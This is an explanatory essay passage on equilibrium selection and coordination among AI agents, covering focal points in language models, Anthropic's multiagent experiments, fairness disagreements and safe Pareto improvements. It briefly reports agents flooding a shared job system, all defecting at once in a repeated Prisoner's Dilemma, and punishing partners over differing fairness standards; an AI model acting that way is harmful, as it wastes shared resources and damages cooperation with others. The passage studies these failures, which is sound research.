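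The answers to individual questions show that two populations can coordinate equally well among themselves and still fail to coordinate with each other. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing each other's answers mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. In Bacharach's terms, the models used a frame that few people would think of. On the question that listed states and Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When a prompt urged them to choose the option most unlike the others, almost all of them switched to Ontario, and their coordination index rose to 2.86, almost equal to the human score of 2.88. Yet a person who chose Florida would have matched almost none of them.

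Telling the models to answer like someone from the city helped more. On a question about times of the week, it moved them to Saturday night, the most popular human answer. It also reduced the loss from mixing people with GPT-oss-120B in Nottingham to 0.49. But it could also lead to overthinking. For example, GPT-oss-120B sometimes picked 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

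Most of the models in these comparisons are old, and the evidence on recent ones is mixed. The models in Hayler and colleagues' cat and dog game gave the same signal opposite meanings, but the newer models that Chirra and colleagues tested wrote programs that worked well with those written by other companies' models. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) measured how individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, respond over hundreds to thousands of independent queries with randomized option names and order. The differences between models were far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

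Agents from the same model family can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could give its branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) any name it liked, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop", so two agents drawn at random would have chosen the same name at least 35 percent of the time. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

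A strong focal point makes coordination harder when agents need to choose differently. Branch names, for example, are useful only if they differ, and the two taxis had to serve different groups of passengers. When Anthropic had agents share a system with limited capacity for running jobs, they all flooded it, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time.

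Anthropic also measured how teams of up to 80 agents divided a software project. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but much of their work conflicted and never entered the main version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their work accepted by rarely touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still had a high acceptance rate. All the teams could talk on a forum throughout, so sharing a model and a means of communication was not enough for agents to divide the work well.

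### Shared training as a source of matching expectations

A model that gives all its agents a shared oracle assumes that their expectations match. In practice, common training data could produce matching expectations, and a modeller could cite it instead of an oracle. Agents trained on the same texts may find the same options prominent, as people from New Haven may have thought of the same railway station. The evidence supports this for copies of one model given the same prompt. It is much weaker for agents from different companies, agents that have spent time in separate groups, and agents paired with people.

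The assumption must also specify which population of agents it covers. Suppose that agents trying to meet choose between Grand Central and the library, and that 90 percent of one company's agents go to Grand Central while 90 percent of another's go to the library. Two agents from the same company meet 82 percent of the time, but two from different companies meet only 18 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent they would achieve by choosing at random. The payoffs are the same for both populations, so a model that contains only payoffs can't predict either figure.

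Even within one population, a cue may stop working if the game or the agents change. Among people, a ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to disrupt coordination on a label. Different models settled on different letters in the naming game, so replacing a model with its successor could move the focal point even if the game stays the same. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes. That variety would make their mistakes less correlated, but it would also leave them with fewer shared focal points.

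## Testing whether a result depends on the equilibrium chosen

A model that contains a selection device can still support sound conclusions, as long as its readers know which of them need the device. A simple check has four parts:

1. List the equilibria that the model allows, including those that are bad for the players.
2. Find the device that chooses among them.
3. Restate the result as true in every equilibrium, in at least one, or only in the one that the device selects.
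4. Give the agents different devices and work out what happens.

The last part matters because agents with different devices may end up outside every equilibrium on the list.

### Do ideal mutual predictors cooperate?

It seems plausible that agents who predict each other perfectly will cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since each can foresee that the other would retaliate against a defection. The version used earlier, with a 60 percent chance of another round after each one, is enough to test this claim.

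The game's equilibria include mutual Trigger, worth a total of 5 to each player, permanent defection, worth 2.5 to each, and some unequal agreements. In one, Ann defects in the opening round while Bob cooperates, both cooperate from then on, and any departure from this plan brings permanent defection. Ann then expects 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 6, and Bob expects 0 + 1.5 × 2 = 3. Bob accepts this because defecting at the start would leave him with 2.5. If they swap roles, Bob expects 6 and Ann expects 3.

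If the agents share a reflective oracle and choose only between Trigger and always defecting, the oracle may answer "Trigger" with probability 1, 2/3 or 0. If the probability is 0, each agent correctly predicts that the other will defect, so defecting is its best reply. A cooperative oracle would rule out permanent defection, but Ann's payoff could still be 5, 6 or 3.

The claim is therefore true in some equilibria and false in others. Assuming that the oracle answers "Trigger" makes it true in all of them, but then the conclusion comes from that assumption. The weaker claim that each player expects at least 2.5 holds in every equilibrium, because any player can secure 1 a round by defecting.

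Even that statement fails when the devices differ. If Ann's oracle leads her to play Trigger and Bob's leads him to defect, she expects only 1.5. Two cooperative plans can also be incompatible. Suppose Ann follows the agreement that lets her defect first, while Bob plays Trigger. Bob responds to her opening defection by defecting for ever. Ann cooperates in the second round, gets nothing, and defects from then on. She expects 3 + 0 + 0.9 = 3.9 and he expects 0 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7. Each would have done better if both had followed Ann's agreement or both had played Trigger.

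A defender of the claim could correctly reply that agents who clash like this were never perfect mutual predictors. But perfect mutual prediction implies only that the agents reach an equilibrium, so the defender still needs a separate argument that they will cooperate.

### Games in which the choice does no harm

In two-player zero-sum games, the choice of equilibrium makes no difference to what the players get from each other. Let $u(x,y)$ be Ann's payoff when she plays *x* and Bob plays *y*, so that Bob's payoff is $-u(x,y)$. If $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria, then

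$$u(x,y) \ge u(x',y) \ge u(x',y') \ge u(x,y') \ge u(x,y).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because Ann can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium, and the second and fourth because Bob can't. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the terms are equal, and every equilibrium has the same value. The equalities also make *x′* and *y* best replies to each other. So if Ann plays her part of one equilibrium and Bob plays his part of another, the result is also an equilibrium, and they can't miscoordinate.

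The proof works only for two players. If we add a landowner to the Stag Hunt who loses whatever the hunters gain, the three-player game is zero-sum, but the hunters still face the same problem. The theorem also doesn't cover opponents who make mistakes, against whom two equilibrium strategies with the same guaranteed value can win different amounts.

Selection is trivial when a game has only one equilibrium. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves a single outcome, as in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The Cournot market described earlier, with two firms, no costs and a price of 12 minus total output, is another example if the firms meet only once. A firm maximizes its profit by subtracting the other's output from 12 and producing half the remainder, so it should never produce more than 6. If neither firm produces more than 6, neither should produce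 less than 3, and that rules out producing more than 4.5. Continuing this process eliminates every output except 4.

J. B. Rosen gave a more general condition for uniqueness in 1965. Suppose each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and each payoff is concave in the player's own action. The equilibrium is unique if there are positive weights $r_i$ such that, for any two different combinations of actions *x* and *x′*,

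$$\sum_i r_i\,(x_i'-x_i)\cdot\big(\nabla_i u_i(x)-\nabla_i u_i(x')\big) > 0,$$

where $\nabla_i u_i$ is the rate at which player *i*'s payoff rises with their own action. If *x* and *x′* were both equilibria, no player could gain by moving from either one towards the other, which would make every term in the sum zero or negative. Cournot firms with this price rule meet the condition however many there are. The Stag Hunt violates it, because hunting stag becomes more rewarding as both hunters do it more.

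When a model has only one equilibrium, the selection device doesn't matter, but the agents' expectations still might not match. With three Cournot firms, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 3 and earn 9. But a firm that expects the others to produce 2 each will produce 4, and a firm that expects the others to produce 4 each will produce 2. Either expectation is compatible with common knowledge of rationality. If all three firms expect the others to produce 2 each, total output is 12, the price is zero and no firm earns anything. In the two-firm market, common knowledge of rationality would have ruled out such mistaken expectations.

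### Guarantees that cover every equilibrium

Two ratios summarize how much the choice of equilibrium can affect the total payoff. The price of anarchy divides the best possible total by the total in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability divides it by the total in the best equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the best possible total is 8, and the two pure equilibria have totals of 8 and 6. The price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33, and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1. Including the mixed equilibrium changes neither ratio, since its total is also 6.

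When the two ratios are equal, the total doesn't depend on which equilibrium the players reach, but how it is divided still may. Ann and Bob's evening out has a total of 3 whether they see the film or play the board game, but they disagree about which to do.

The worst equilibrium in the Stag Hunt gives a total payoff of 6. The long-run averages of no-regret learners can't fall below this total either, because each hunter could have had 3 by always hunting hare. But two hunters who meet once and choose different animals can do worse. One gets nothing and the other gets 3, so their total is 3, half that of the worst equilibrium. The best possible total is then 2.67 times the actual one, twice the price of anarchy.

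*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to ask other kinds of questions over all equilibria. Its causal games are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. Each decision also has a node for the rule the agent follows. A rationality relation specifies which rules the agent might adopt, given the payoffs, the probabilities and the other agents' rules. The relation can allow several rules, so it records the modeller's assumption about rationality without requiring the modeller to pick one rule. A combination of rules that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome. If each agent makes one decision and the relations require best replies, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria.

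In their example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees that decision and chooses whether to offer a job. There are three kinds of equilibrium: nobody goes to university, some of the hard-working do, or everyone does. The worker's average payoffs are 5, 4 and 3.5. Three questions about the worker then get different kinds of answer:

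| Question | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| How well off is a worker who went to university? | 4 or 3.5 |
| What if someone forces the worker to go, and the hiring system hasn't adapted? | As low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5 |
| What if a lottery decides who goes, and the hiring system adapts? | 4.25 |

Only the lottery question has a single answer. A degree obtained by lottery gives no information about temperament, so the system's best policy is always to offer a job. Hammond and colleagues also allow a modeller to check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium, to report the highest and lowest answers, or to assign probabilities to the equilibria. They contrast their approach with an older framework, settable systems, in which the modeller includes the procedure for picking an equilibrium in the model. Both approaches make the selection assumption explicit.

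Best-reply relations still exclude miscoordination, because mismatched rules don't satisfy them. A modeller can include miscoordination by loosening the relations. In the Stag Hunt, if the relations allow each hunter either action whatever the other's rule, all four outcomes count as rational, and the lowest total payoff is 3.

### Agents trained to different standards of fairness

Separate teams can easily create mismatched devices by accident when each trains its agents to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using a game in which two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. An agent that wants the highest total should choose the first option, and one that wants to help the worse-off player should choose the second. Both standards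 are impartial, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria.

The researchers trained agents with two methods, one that anticipates how the other agent will learn and one based on tit for tat. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, independently trained agents usually cooperated when paired in cross-play, because only one outcome looked like cooperation. In games with several fair outcomes, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones.

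One of these games takes place on a grid with coins. Some coins need both players, and always collecting those gives the highest total but favours one player. Reducing the inequality means letting the other player collect some coins alone. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair between 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, and 1, for the best result by either standard. The tit-for-tat agents scored:

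| Agent in one role | Other agent wants highest total | Other agent wants less inequality | Other agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Wants less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement was disastrous with the roles assigned one way and almost harmless when they were swapped. This is probably because only one role has coins to claim, and the other has to tolerate the claim. The researchers observed agents punishing partners who were merely following a different impartial standard.

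Agents that accepted either standard avoided most of the damage. But when a flexible agent meets a partner that accepts only one standard, it ends up following that one, so each designer has a reason to make their own agent the inflexible one.

These were small networks in simple games, and most later cross-play tests involve a different problem. The language models that Chirra and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote highly compatible policies for Hanabi, Yokai and Overcooked. In those games all the players share one payoff and have nothing to divide, so the results provide little evidence of how such models would handle two incompatible ideas of a fair deal.

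### Improvements that hold however the game is played

Players can sometimes benefit without settling which equilibrium to play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. Each representative chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both will arm. If both also demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3.

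The countries don't know how their representatives will play this game, but they can publicly bind the representatives to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. Without armies, such a clash is actually worth 1 to each side.

| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs representatives use without armies | Actual payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
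| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. The countries get the same result in three of the four cases and a much better one when both representatives demand the desert. If the representatives play the mixed equilibrium, for example, each demands the desert with probability 1/4. War would have broken out one time in sixteen, and avoiding it raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If each representative wrongly expects the other to give way, both countries get 1 instead of −3. This change is a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have gone. That includes cases where the players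 fail to coordinate on an equilibrium, which the price of anarchy does not cover.

The argument assumes that the representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing those actions doesn't change how they play. It also assumes that they play isomorphic games, which differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, in the same way. Evidence on focal points gives some reason to doubt this second assumption, since both people and language models respond to names. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version that may avoid this difficulty, in which the representatives play as if in the original game and the countries replace only the war with a peaceful outcome. In either version, each country's instructions must depend on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*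 (2025) makes essentially the same assumptions about play but studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often such improvements exist in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions each. Instructions like those in the desert example worked in 6.4 percent of the games. The share rose to 46.3 percent when players could commit in advance to actions and payments for each result of a symbolic game played on paper. In 71 percent of those cases, however, only one player could gain.

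They also propose that the players sell a security to an outsider. Take a game of Chicken in which each driver loses $9 in a crash and the payoffs from any other outcome total $6. The drivers play it on paper, commit to an actual outcome that totals $6, and sell a security that pays $24 if the paper game ends in a crash. Payments leave each driver with what the paper result would have given them, plus half the sale price. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium, where each drives on with probability 1/6, would pay up to $24 × 1/36, or about 67 cents. This shifts the task of guessing which equilibrium the drivers will play from the drivers to the buyer.

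### Choosing among the improvements

Several safe improvements may be available, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Suppose the countries could also agree that when both demand the desert without armies, the first country gets it peacefully. Both would still prefer this to war, but the second country would prefer the original plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that choosing among safe improvements is itself a selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept any safe improvement the other demands, provided it leaves no further safe improvement to make. Accepting is usually better than having no safe improvement, but it rewards the player who makes the demand.

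How often players disagree about which improvement is best depends on the kind of improvement. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, both players had the same favourite in about 97 percent of the cases where instructions like the countries' worked. Paper games with payments produced far more disputes. When the players disagreed and one got their favourite, the other gained on average only 9 percent of the most they could have.

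*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer for programs that read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

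A renegotiating program works out what the two programs would do by default. If the result is inefficient, the program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set may depend on the other program. If the two programs' sets overlap, a common rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the default stands. Because they announce sets, the programs don't have to propose exactly the same improvement.

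The lowest payoff either person gets in any efficient outcome is 1. Suppose the first person adds to her set the outcomes that give the second person exactly 1 and herself at least 1. These give him no more than the least he could get from an efficient deal, so he has no new reason to resist her favourite slot, and she loses nothing by adding them. If he does the same, the sets overlap and both get at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this works in general, and that no payoff above this minimum is guaranteed.

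The proof assumes that each player is certain the other's program won't punish a willingness to renegotiate, and it breaks ties by assuming that players who are indifferent about adding an outcome will add it. The programs must also share a rule for picking an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that no player has a stake in which rule they use, so agreeing on one involves no bargaining. The players still have to coordinate on the same rule, as in the lever game.

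The guaranteed minimum can also be very low. In the desert game, the outcome where only one country is armed is efficient, because no other outcome gives the armed country as much as 5. The unarmed country gets −5, and either country could be the unarmed one, so the guaranteed minimum for each is −5, which is worse than war. The theorem is useful in this game only if the players first remove the dominated actions.

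The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, treats the selection problem as only partly solved in its research agenda. It aims to relax the assumptions about beliefs and about what agents can verify. It also raises the concern that agents who expect conflict to do little harm may make higher demands before any improvement is chosen. Anticipating this, their counterparts may agree to an improvement only if taking part doesn't encourage such demands, but how they would check that is an open question.
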